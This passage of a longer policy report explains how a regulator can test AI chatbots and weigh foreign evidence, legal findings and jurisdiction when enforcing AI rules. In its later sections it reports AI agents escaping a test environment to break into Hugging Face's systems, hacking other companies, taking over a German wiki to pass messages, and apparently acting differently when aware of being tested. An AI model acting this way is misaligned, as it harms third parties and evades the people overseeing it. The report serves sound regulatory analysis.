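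A's figure of 4% is also an estimate. If it comes from four harmful answers in 100, the true rate in A could plausibly be as low as 1.1%, and at that rate B would get no harmful answers in 100 trials about a third of the time. If it comes from 40 in 1,000, the lowest plausible rate is about 2.9%, and B's chance of getting no harmful answers falls to about 5%. B should therefore ask A for the counts as well as the percentage.

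The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that both authorities measure the same thing. Asking one question 100 times tests only that wording. Levy and Perl cite research in which small wording changes made leading models switch between refusing and complying in 5–20% of cases. B's testers should vary the question as real customers would, with brand names, tablet colours and spelling mistakes, and start a new conversation each time so that earlier answers don't affect later ones.

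The scoring method can create a difference where none exists. Many testers use another AI model to judge answers. According to *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), changing the instructions to one such judge moved DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers from 13.3% to 37.5%. In the joint language exercise, the AI judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese answers, often because it accepted answers that gave a warning and then harmful instructions. Gringras found that replacing multiple-choice questions with open ones, which also needed a different scoring method, shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 points.

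The simplest remedy is for B to obtain the app's original answers from A and have one pharmacist mark both sets without knowing which country each answer came from. B can then tell whether the app behaves differently in the two countries or A's investigators were stricter.

### What local tests can miss

A clean result holds only until somebody changes the product. Repeating 600 trials every week would be tedious, but cheaper checks can show when a repeat is necessary. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent a model a one-letter prompt and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. An hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large gateway returned these probabilities.

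The method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the model's answers. It uses prompts for which two next words are almost equally likely, so even a small change to the model can change which word it picks. It works best with the model's randomness at its lowest setting, which a customer of a pharmacy app normally cannot choose, so B would need access to the app's connection to the model. Neither method shows whether a change made the advice better or worse, so the authority still has to repeat the dosing trials when it detects one.

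A model may also behave differently during a test. In the joint agent exercise, some agents wrote that they were in a simulation. One followed its instructions to create a false identity and submit an official application with it, while advising the user to use such simulations responsibly. It is unclear whether it would have refused a request it believed was real. Companies can also cheat, as Volkswagen did with software that recognised emissions tests and made its diesel cars run more cleanly during them. B's testers can reduce both risks by using ordinary customer accounts and realistic questions, and by comparing the results with real conversations from the company's records.

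Short trials cannot detect a harm that builds up over months. Even the length of a single conversation can matter. *PowerBench* cites a study by Marx and Dunaiski in which language had a significant effect on harmful output in conversations of several turns, but not in single requests. For a harm such as emotional dependence, 600 harmless answers to separate questions would be almost irrelevant. The authority would have to look at long-term users through complaints, doctors' reports and the company's own data. It should also check how long people in B have had the product. If the chatbot arrived there a year later than in A, there may be no cases only because nobody has used it for long enough.

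## Judging foreign evidence

B's authority can test how the pharmacy app behaves now. To learn what the chatbot told the two patients in A, or whether the developer already knew about the fault, it has to use evidence that others collected under another country's law and decide how much that evidence proves.

### Standards of proof

A standard of proof is how sure a decision-maker must be before acting. Reasonable suspicion, the lowest of the common standards, requires specific facts that would make a sensible person suspect a breach, even if innocence is still more likely. The balance of probabilities requires the breach to be more likely than not. Beyond reasonable doubt, which criminal courts in English-speaking countries apply, requires near certainty, though judges avoid putting a number on it.

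Authorities can usually open an inquiry on suspicion. Britain's competition authority, for instance, may demand documents once it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. Fines require stronger evidence, and legal systems differ on how strong it must be. British competition cases are decided on the balance of probabilities, while the EU's courts give the company the benefit of any doubt.

Suppose B's authority receives 100 foreign warnings of similar quality, and 30 of them concern products that are dangerous in B. If it questions all 100 companies, 70 waste some days answering letters. If it fines all 100, it punishes 70 companies that did nothing wrong. But if it insists on a better-than-even chance of danger before asking any questions, it never looks into the 30 dangerous products, because the facts that would raise the odds are in the companies' files. An authority gets its proof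 through an inquiry, so it makes little sense to require proof before opening one.

B also has to find out which standard of proof A used. A criminal conviction in A is strong support for a civil case in B, but an interim order that A issued on suspicion gives B only a reason for suspicion. When prosecutors in A drop a case, the evidence may only have fallen short of the criminal standard, and it might still meet B's standard.

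### What the law does with findings from elsewhere

Several fields of law already have rules on how much weight to give someone else's decision. In EU competition law, the weight depends on where the victim sues. Under Article 9 of Directive 2014/104, a final ruling by a national competition authority binds the courts of its own country when victims sue for damages. If Germany's authority rules that two lift makers fixed prices, a customer who sues in Germany does not have to prove the price-fixing again. A customer who sues in Portugal can present the German ruling as at least prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that proves the point unless the other side rebuts it. The European Commission had wanted such rulings to bind courts throughout the EU, but the member states' governments removed that from the draft. Article 9 does not oblige Portugal's competition authority to open its own case.

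For older claims that fall outside the directive, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Repsol*, a case about contracts between an oil company and a petrol station, that a final national decision still shifts the burden of proof to the company (*No binding effect of NCA decisions*, Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2023). The burden shifts only if the lawsuit and the decision concern the same conduct, companies, period and territory.

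American securities law lets a regulator punish a firm based on a foreign regulator's finding. Govinfo's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers* covers brokers that a foreign financial regulator has found to have lied in an application, broken foreign securities rules, helped others to break them or failed to supervise staff who did. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can censure such a broker, limit its business, suspend it for up to 12 months or revoke its registration. The SEC does not have to prove the foreign misconduct again, but it must give the broker notice and the opportunity for a hearing, and find that the sanction is in the public interest. The section does not require the SEC to check whether the foreign procedure was fair, though a broker could presumably raise that at the hearing.

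The development banks go further. Five of them, including the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, agreed in April 2010 to enforce each other's debarments, which exclude a firm from contracts that a bank finances. This arrangement is usually called cross debarment, as in the encyclopedia entry *Cross Debarment* (2015). Under the World Bank's *Agreement for Mutual Enforcement of Debarment Decisions*, each bank promises to use the same definitions of fraud, corruption, coercion and collusion, to separate its investigators from the people who decide, to notify the accused and let them respond, and to find misconduct only if it is "more probable than not".

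When one bank debars a firm, the others must enforce the debarment as soon as practicable if it meets six conditions. It must rest at least partly on one of the four shared offences, be public, have an initial period of more than a year, be issued after the deciding bank joined the agreement, and come within ten years of the misconduct. It must also not have been imposed in recognition of a decision by a national authority or another international body. A bank may decline to enforce a debarment that conflicts with its legal or other institutional considerations, if it promptly tells the others.

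This adoption is automatic, and the firm gets no second hearing. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that a sanction on one company can affect related companies and often leads the banks to refer the matter to national authorities.

American courts have a rule for lawyers who lose their licence elsewhere. Michigan's courts had disbarred George Radford for misconduct, but he still belonged to the US Supreme Court's bar and used that membership to present himself in Detroit as a respectable lawyer. In *Selling v. Radford* (1917), the justices held that Michigan's order did not bind them but that they could not ignore it. They would accept it unless the Michigan record showed that Radford had lacked notice or a chance to be heard, that the proof was too weak, or that some other grave reason made disbarment unjust. They gave him 30 days to file that record and argue from it, but did not allow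 him a new trial.

Those exceptions matter in practice. *In re Ruffalo* (1968) concerned a lawyer whom a federal appeals court had disbarred using only the record from Ohio. According to FindLaw, Ohio's disciplinary board had added the decisive charge after the hearing began, and the Supreme Court held that this lack of notice had denied him due process. Courts still apply the rule. Syfert's *In the Matter of the Petition of Selling*, a list of later rulings that cite the case, includes a 2023 decision in which a federal appeals court found that none of the three exceptions applied and disbarred the lawyer.

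### The English objection

English civil courts start from the opposite position. In *Hollington v Hewthorn* (1943), a father sued over a car crash. His son, who had been driving, died before the trial, so the father tried to prove the other driver's negligence with that driver's conviction for careless driving. The Court of Appeal refused to admit the conviction, reasoning that it was only another court's opinion and that its weight could not be judged without trying the case again.

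Parliament reversed the result in 1968 for convictions by British courts, but left foreign convictions out. A committee of lawyers had recommended this exclusion in 1967, and its reasons still apply to any foreign finding. Judges would need experts to explain the foreign law and procedure. Courts could not compel the foreign witnesses to attend, so an accused person would struggle to show that the conviction was wrong, especially if it came from a remote country.

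The UK Supreme Court applied the rule as recently as December 2025, in *Evans (Respondent) v Barclays Bank Plc and others (Appellants)*. Several banks faced a claim for damages over traders who had shared sensitive information in chatrooms. The Court of Appeal had drawn support from a detailed European Commission decision about a different bank, Credit Suisse, and a different chatroom. The Supreme Court held that the Credit Suisse decision could not prove facts against banks that had no chance to contest it. It also criticised the lower court for writing as if there had been one cartel, when the Commission had found three.

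Courts treat domestic findings the same way. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, reports that a judge excluded a final notice from Britain's own financial regulator when the insurer AXA sued Santander. Curtis (2026), in *A reminder of the limits of earlier factual findings in subsequent proceedings*, describes a family dispute over a farming company in which an employment judge had ruled that Richard Morgan and his wife were not employees. The High Court disregarded that ruling, heard the evidence itself and found that they were. The best argument for the rule is that two competent judges can disagree about the same people.

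The rule restricts what can prove a fact at trial, but does not stop anyone from reading the foreign decision. The UK Supreme Court accepted that at an early stage a court may use such a decision to identify evidence that is likely to be available later. It also distinguished a decision's conclusions, which are inadmissible, from the evidence it records, which a court may consider. If A's order quotes the chatbot's answers, an English court could consider the quotations and ignore A's view of them.

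The rule also does not apply in family proceedings. In *Re W-A (Children: Foreign Conviction)* (2022), a man with a Spanish conviction for sexually abusing a child had moved in with a woman and her two daughters. The Court of Appeal admitted the conviction as presumptive proof, so he had to show on the balance of probabilities that the court should not rely on it. The judges reasoned that excluding relevant evidence would defeat the purpose of family proceedings, which is to protect children.

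Much of the difference between these rules comes from the purpose of each proceeding. In *Hollington* and *Evans*, one private party wanted money from another. The SEC, the development banks and the bar of the Supreme Court were all deciding whether to keep dealing with somebody who might harm the public. On that reasoning, B has a good case for relying on A's finding to restrict dosing advice, and a weaker one for relying on it to fine the developer. But a long restriction can cost a company more than a fine, so B should still hear the company before making a protective measure permanent.

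### Five conditions for relying on a finding

Despite their differences, the rules and the objections to them keep returning to the same concerns. Together these make a usable test.

| Condition | Where the law uses it | What B should ask about A's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Competent authority | Article 9, the SEC's rule and the banks' agreement all specify whose findings count | Did A's law give this authority the power to decide the question, and is its decision final? |
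| Fair hearing | *Selling* and the banks' agreement | Did the developer have notice of the allegations and a chance to answer them? |
| Disclosed evidence | *Selling*, where the court could examine the state record | Will A hand over the conversations and test results, or only the order? |
| Matching legal question | *Repsol* and the banks' shared definitions | Did A decide the same point that B's law requires B to decide? |
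| Right of rebuttal | *Re W-A*, and Article 9 when a ruling crosses a border | Can the company still show B that A was wrong? |

A finding that meets all five conditions can reasonably stand as proof unless the company rebuts it. One that fails a condition still has some value. For example, if A will not release its evidence, B can open an inquiry but should not fine anyone based on A's order alone.

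The fourth condition will often be the hardest to meet. A may have found that the chatbot broke a rule against misleading advertising, while the relevant law in B concerns product safety. B can then use the facts in A's file, such as the wording of the advice, but has to reach its own legal conclusion. Even a fair decision about the chatbot does not establish how the pharmacy app behaves, so the test does not settle whether A's findings apply to the app.

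B must apply the conditions to each company separately. The developer may have had a full hearing in A, but the pharmacy chain took no part in it. Using A's finding as proof against the chain would repeat the mistake the Supreme Court corrected in *Evans*, where the findings concerned a different company and different conduct. B needs evidence about the app to act against the chain.

An AI developer may find rebuttal easier than the man convicted in Spain did, because the developer often holds the best records of what happened. So when the evidence is incomplete, B can proceed fairly by putting A's transcripts to the company and asking it to produce its own.

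### What AI evidence can prove

The conditions above concern formal findings, but much of the evidence that reaches B will be less formal. For each item, B has to ask whether it can authenticate the item, meaning confirm where it came from and that nobody has altered it, and whether it can reproduce the behaviour the item shows.

| Evidence | What B can authenticate | What B can repeat |
|---|---|---|
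| Conversation logs | The text, time and account, by comparing the user's copy with the developer's record | The same questions, if the same version and instructions still exist |
| Company admissions | Who made the statement, when, and to whom | The tests behind the statement, if the company supplies them |
| Evaluator reports | The author, the version tested and the raw answers | The trials, given the prompts, settings and scoring rules |
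| User complaints | That the person used the product and, with consent, the medical record | The question asked, but not the injury |
| Press reports | Publication, and any document or named witness behind the story | Only behaviour that the article describes in enough detail |
| Court settlements | The parties and any public terms | Nothing in the settlement itself |

A screenshot is the weakest form of conversation log, since anybody can edit the text on a web page before capturing it. An investigator should ask the patient to open the account and export the conversation while an official watches. The authority can then compute a code from the exported file, as it would for a file of weights, so anyone can later check that the copy is unchanged. The developer's server record is a separate source and should also show the model version and system instructions. If the two records match, a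 forgery is very unlikely.

An authentic log proves what the chatbot wrote, but B would want A's hospital notes or a witness to show that the patient followed the advice. Failure to reproduce the answer is weak evidence against the log, because the fault may be rare or the model may have changed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a company running an application often cannot control when its supplier updates the model. The pharmacy chain may therefore be unable to restore the version that gave the advice.

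A company rarely invents facts that damage it, so an admission is good evidence of the facts admitted. Its reassurances deserve less weight. For example, OpenAI's first report about credentials in the Medicare case was mistaken. B should ask for the logs behind both.

Settlements need more caution, and some are stronger evidence than others. When a family settles with a chatbot company, no court has decided anything, and the company may have paid to avoid legal costs or publicity. American agencies also often settle with companies that neither admit nor deny the allegations. A European Commission settlement decision is stronger evidence, because the company admits taking part in the conduct in return for a smaller fine or none. But it contains little detail. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary of *Evans*, the decision against Credit Suisse, which did not settle, describes the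 evidence in far more detail than the decisions against the banks that did. A contested decision is therefore usually more useful to B, even though a settled one contains an admission.

Even English courts can accept evaluator reports as evidence. In *Rogers & Anor v Hoyle* (2013), a family sued the pilot of a vintage Tiger Moth after a passenger died in a crash. The pilot argued that the official accident report was only opinion. The High Court judge admitted it because it contained investigators' observations, witness accounts and the views of qualified experts, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2014. HFW's *Landmark English Court of Appeal decision* (2014) explains that the pilot had objected to findings with no named author and to the lack of word-for-word witness statements, and that the judges thought these affected only how much weight the report deserved.

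An AI evaluator's report has a similar mixture of observations and opinions, but the investigation behind it may be much weaker. British accident inspectors have legal powers to reach the wreckage, the flight recorders and the maker's records, and must let people whose reputation is at stake comment on a draft. Many AI evaluators see only what the developer allows. B should therefore find out what access the evaluator had, who paid, whether the company could reply, and what the model was compared with. Lee and colleagues note that evaluators often have no settled right answer to measure against and so argue that a system is no worse than an existing one. Such a report may show that the chatbot matches its rivals without showing that any of them is safe. Dosing answers are easier to judge because a pharmacist can say whether they are wrong.

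Complaints and press reports usually justify an inquiry but little else. Their number can mislead, because complaints increase after news coverage and twenty articles may all be based on one lawsuit. B should trace each report to its origin and count the origins. Journalists often refuse to name a source, but B can still test the behaviour described or ask the company about it.

### Getting evidence from abroad

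The developer can be the fastest source of evidence if B's law lets its authority demand records from foreign companies that sell there. Otherwise, B has to go through another country's institutions, and the right route depends on the kind of case.

Agreements between regulators suit an administrative inquiry best. Securities regulators have the most developed one, a 2002 memorandum with more than 120 signatories, each of which agrees to obtain records for the others. American law allows the SEC to investigate at a foreign regulator's request even if the conduct would be legal in the United States. The SEC can issue subpoenas in these investigations, and OpenJurist's *15 USC 78u* sets the penalty for defying them without just cause at a fine of up to $1,000, a year in prison or both. A request for papers already on file may take a few weeks, and one that needs fresh investigation can take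 months. EU data protection authorities must help each other within one month of a request. AI regulators have no worldwide agreement of this kind.

The Hague Evidence Convention of 1970 lets courts obtain evidence abroad for civil and commercial lawsuits. A court in one country sends a letter of request to a central authority in another, which passes it to a local court to question the witness or obtain the document. Only a judicial authority can send the letter, so a regulator normally cannot use the convention for its own investigation. Many countries also refuse requests for the broad exchange of documents that comes before an American trial. Requests normally take several months, and some take more than a year.

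Mutual legal assistance is for criminal cases. Prosecutors in B send a request through their justice ministry to C's, and C may refuse if the conduct is not a crime there, which could easily be true of bad dosing advice. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer requests. Newer arrangements avoid some of that delay. Britain and Australia each have an agreement with the United States that lets their investigators send orders for data about serious crimes directly to American companies. Since August 2026, EU prosecutors and judges have been able to order many online service providers to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. It is less clear whether the EU rules cover chatbots, because they apply to services that let users communicate with each other or that store and process data for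 them.

An AI company can delete logs and replace a model well within ten months, so preserving evidence is more urgent than obtaining it. Members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime can ask one another to have computer data preserved for at least 60 days while they prepare a formal request, but only in criminal matters. B's consumer authority would have to write to the developer and the pharmacy chain itself on the day it learns of A's order, telling them to keep the conversations, the instructions and a working copy of the model version that gave the advice. If the developer might refuse, B should ask A to issue the same demand, because A already has a case open.

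## Finding the legal power to act

B's authority may have A's file, its own test results and a preserved copy of the model, and still lack the power to act on them. It needs a law that covers what the company did and a way to make the company obey.

### What links a company to a country

Jurisdiction is a country's power to apply its law to a person or event. It usually rests on conduct in the country, effects there, or a product offered there.

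Conduct is the simplest ground for jurisdiction. A country may regulate what people do on its territory, even if the harm occurs elsewhere. In the invented case, the developer trains and runs the model in C, so C's authority can examine that work, including tests of models that never go on sale.

Under the effects principle, a country can act on conduct abroad that causes harm at home. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight people died. An international court ruled the next year that Turkey could prosecute the French officer on watch, because the harm had occurred on a Turkish ship. Competition authorities use the same principle against foreign cartels, and the EU's courts accept it if the conduct would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. The principle also helps explain why several countries could each investigate the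 chatbot Grok over sexualised images of their own residents.

A country can also set conditions for anyone who sells in its market. Article 2 of the AI Act, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. For AI systems, it also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use the system's output. A firm in India that ranks job applicants with AI for a German employer would fall under the Act even if it sold no software in Germany.

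A website that people in B can merely open is a weaker link. In consumer disputes, the EU's courts look for signs that the seller was targeting the country, such as prices in its currency or a phone number with an international code. The pharmacy app is in B's language and has customers there, so it easily meets that test.

### A harm abroad as proof of a risk at home

None of these grounds gives B power over the injuries to the two patients in A. The developer ran the model in C, the chatbot was available in A, and the patients went to hospital in A. If B fined the developer for those injuries, it would be applying its law to events with no connection to B. It could also punish the company for something A had already punished. Within the EU, Article 99 of the AI Act directs authorities setting a fine to consider whether another authority has already fined the same company for the same breach.

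B can still use the injuries as evidence. If its law forbids the sale of dangerous products in B, the hospital admissions help to show that the pharmacy app is dangerous, just as brake failures in one country help to show that a car sold in another is unsafe. B's case then concerns the sale of the app in B.

This affects how B should write its decision. If the order reads "the chatbot injured two people in A, so the developer must pay", the company has a good ground for appeal. That ground is much weaker if the order states that the app runs on the same model, that the app told users to double a dose in 12 of 600 local trials, and that the app must therefore stop giving dosing advice.

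A foreign harm can lead to a local punishment in other ways. B's legislature can create a duty that a foreign event triggers, as the United States did for drug companies. If a company conceals a death in Lima from the FDA, its breach is the failure to report, which concerns the FDA directly. The foreign harm can also prove what the company knew. If the developer receives A's order on 1 March but leaves the fault in the pharmacy app until June, B can fine it for supplying a product in B that it knew was dangerous. In the EU this knowledge could decide a case, because the Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model only for an intentional or negligent breach.

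### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* describes Hugging Face as American, but it operates worldwide, and the incident also affected customers in the EU. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters.

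OpenAI's conduct took place mainly in the United States. The break-in had effects in the United States and the EU, and OpenAI sells other models almost everywhere. A country where the break-in affected nobody could use it only as evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. That evidence would have been valuable to Australia, because no official there yet knew about the June intrusion into the Medicare portal. The Hugging Face news could have prompted the government to ask OpenAI whether its agents had also reached Australian systems.

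American authorities have the simplest jurisdiction. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's head office is in San Francisco, so the state can rely on what the company did there without tracing which customers the attack affected. A legal nonprofit had already sued under California's computer crime law, a case that OpenAI calls completely without merit. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists an Axios report that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. None of these allegations and inquiries is yet a finding that B could rely on.

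### What the EU asked, and what Virkkunen said

Both companies told the European Commission about the incidents before they became public, officials said in Foo's report. This was at the end of July, when the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Its first formal requests, in late August, went beyond the two companies to more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler.

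Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, has said fairly little about individual companies. In August she confirmed to Euractiv that the first requests had been sent (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*), but did not say who had received them. In Dublin on 14 October she said that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, and that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that she did not name OpenAI or Anthropic in that speech.

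The names came from news reports. On 9 October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after the attacks. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation and reported that the AI Office sent the requests because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen's published remarks and these reports contain no conclusion that either company broke the law.

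According to a spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by November the Commission had further questions about the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The question about effects in the EU is partly about jurisdiction, since the Commission's argument for applying the Act to these incidents depends on those effects.

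OpenAI has also filed a report about another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the incident happened in the spring and that the Commission confirmed receiving the report but would not say when. A company may file such a report as a precaution, so the filing does not show that the Act required it.

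### Whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any "research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act therefore "very clearly" does not apply to testing. He thought it was a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

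The Act's definitions support him. The systemic-risk duties fall on providers, and a provider is someone who develops a model and places it on the market. Placing it on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, in the course of business. An agent that breaks into a server has not been supplied to anybody. Article 2(8) keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act, but the Act uses that term for planned trials of a system in its intended use, which does not describe an escape well.

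The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", sale or use. The word "development" would seem to add little if the Act ignored everything that happens before release. A lawyer on Scannell's side could answer that poor training data is also a risk from development, and that it may cause harm only after release.

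A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, offered a compromise under which the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing but can do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is persuasive as policy, because victims suffer the same harm whether or not the model was on sale, but it is weaker as a reading of the law. The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when a company markets a model or puts it into service, and the article does not mention escape. Courts are usually reluctant to uphold a fine that depends on an exception the legislature did not write.

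Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the companies placed the models on the EU market. But Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, names one of OpenAI's two models as Sol, its flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU in July, the exemption would no longer cover tests of Sol, and Scannell's argument would protect only the other model.

The Commission also has a safer route. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models with systemic risk in the EU, so the Commission can ask whether their safeguards for those models are adequate and treat the escapes as evidence. It would be using an event outside the Act's scope to prove a risk the Act covers, as B does with the injuries in A. This is enough to justify questions, but a fine for the escape itself would probably have to survive a challenge in the EU's Court of Justice.

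Even if Scannell is right about the exemption, Article 2(8) requires companies to follow other EU law while they test, and national laws against hacking may apply too. But an American company that used a dangerous model only in its own offices might have no duty under the Act to reduce the risk that its agents attack European systems.

### From a question to a fine

The Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, through the AI Office. A member state can ask it to act but cannot itself fine OpenAI under Article 55. The Commission has four main powers.

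| Power | What the Commission can do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Require the documents that the Act makes providers keep, and anything else necessary to assess compliance | A stated legal basis, purpose and deadline, and a warning about fines |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, with access through an API or to the source code if necessary | Consultation of the AI Board, on which member states sit, and either insufficient information or a systemic risk to investigate |
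| Restriction (Article 93) | Request safety measures, or that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A measure that is "necessary and appropriate"; to require risk-reducing measures, also an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach, preliminary findings, and a chance for the provider to reply |

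The Commission can make a request under Article 91 without suspecting a breach, but compliance is not voluntary. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing to answer, and can also fine one for withholding access to a model or ignoring a requested restriction.

Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 75a, which the EU added in July for certain AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request. Article 91, which covers models, has no such option, so a model provider that assumed from the title that answering was voluntary would be taking a risk.

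The Commission can skip some of these steps. It can fine a provider without restricting the model first, and Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before a withdrawal, though a company would probably argue that a withdrawal without tests was disproportionate. An evaluation requires specialised staff. Stan's July article put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people, though independent experts can help. The Act's scientific panel, a group of outside specialists, can also formally alert the Office that a model poses a concrete risk, which is one of the grounds for an evaluation. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Euronews reported that the panel's experts warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported.

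As far as was publicly known, the Commission was still only asking questions in late November. Several civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to have it use its other powers too, up to removal from the market, according to Uuk. The US government objects to EU enforcement against American companies.

### How one member state's measure spreads

The Article 79 procedure, the EU's form of automatic adoption, applies to AI systems, not models. Suppose B is in the EU and the pharmacy chain offers its app in ten member states. B's authority needs "sufficient reason" to think the app presents a risk before evaluating it. If the authority then orders a correction, the chain must correct the app everywhere in the EU.

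Suppose the chain does nothing, so B restricts the app at home. The Commission and the other member states receive B's notice on 25 March. The notice must identify the app and its suppliers, explain the alleged breach and the risk, and include the chain's arguments in its defence.

If nobody objects by 25 June, all the other member states must restrict the app. If another state objects, the Commission must decide by 25 September, six months from the notice. If it upholds B's measure, all member states must restrict the app; otherwise, B must lift the measure. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the Commission has 60 days to decide.

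Silence therefore counts as consent, so a mistake by B could spread across the EU because no other authority had time to check it within three months.

The procedure applies only when a system breaches the AI Act, and a chatbot that gives bad medical advice may not yet be in breach. The Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and a company can meet the transparency rules by telling users that they are talking to a machine. If there is no breach, B would have to use its laws on medical devices or product safety, which the Act leaves in place.

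National authorities also cannot use the procedure against systems that the AI Office handles, such as the developer's own chatbot. The Office has had exclusive competence for these systems since 27 July 2026 under the amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. If A's authority were in the EU, it could send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office would have four months to say whether it would act.

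### Companies with nothing in the country

An authority may have jurisdiction over a company and still be unable to make it pay. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and built a search engine that identifies people for the police. It has no office in the EU. EU and UK data protection law still covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in those places, even if they sell nothing there.

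| Authority | Penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | March 2022 |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million | May 2022 |
| Greece | €20 million | July 2022 |
| France | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying | October 2022 and May 2023 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million | September 2024 |

The EU penalties total almost €96 million, and Clearview is not known to have paid any of them. It called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable, arguing that it had no place of business or customers in the EU. Later authorities mostly repeated the reasoning of earlier ones, and each new fine added little pressure because no authority could seize Clearview's assets.

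The UK case against Clearview shows how long it can take to settle jurisdiction alone. In 2023 a tribunal cancelled the UK fine because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and security agencies, whose work it considered outside UK data protection law. On 7 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling, holding that a private company is not exempt merely because it serves foreign governments, and that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people in the UK. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal, so more than three years after the fine, the regulator still had no final judgment to collect on.

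Even a final judgment may not help a regulator much. Courts traditionally refuse to collect another country's fines, and most American states' laws on recognising foreign money judgments exclude fines and penalties. The regulator then has to find assets somewhere else.

Ofcom is the UK regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act against websites and apps. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee dated 6 October, Griffiths (2026) wrote that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise, it often has to hire private specialists abroad to look for the company's owners and property, and some companies have registered in places that keep few records to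 avoid being traced.

These figures probably exaggerate the difficulty with large AI developers. Griffiths explained that Ofcom had concentrated on small, risky services, most of them overseas, and expected bigger firms to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic have European offices and customers they want to keep. The figures are a better guide to what would happen with a small company that builds a companion chatbot on a downloaded model and runs it from a country with little regulation.

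Ofcom can also ask a court to cut off a service's income from Britain or block it there, but only while the service is breaching its duties. A site that shuts out British users is no longer in breach, so Ofcom cannot seek a blocking order merely because the fine remains unpaid. Griffiths suggested that Parliament allow orders for non-payment and against sites that have withdrawn but could easily return. He also proposed that grounds for suspicion be enough for an interim order in urgent cases, because such an order currently requires nearly as much evidence as a final one.

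The chatbot's withdrawal from B may be enough to protect B's residents, since it could no longer give them bad advice. B can also act against local businesses that use the product. Sweden fined its own police about €250,000 in 2021 for using Clearview's search engine, and B could order the pharmacy chain to switch off the app even if the developer never responded. The AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU before they start selling there. This gives the AI Office a contact, but a company that intends to ignore the Act can ignore this requirement too.

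Blocking is much less effective against an agent that attacks computers. The Medicare portal was exposed because it was connected to the internet, and the agent could have entered it even if OpenAI had served no customers in Australia. Against such attacks, a country without leverage over the developer has to rely on its own computer security and on the home authority.

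## Deciding when to act and how strongly

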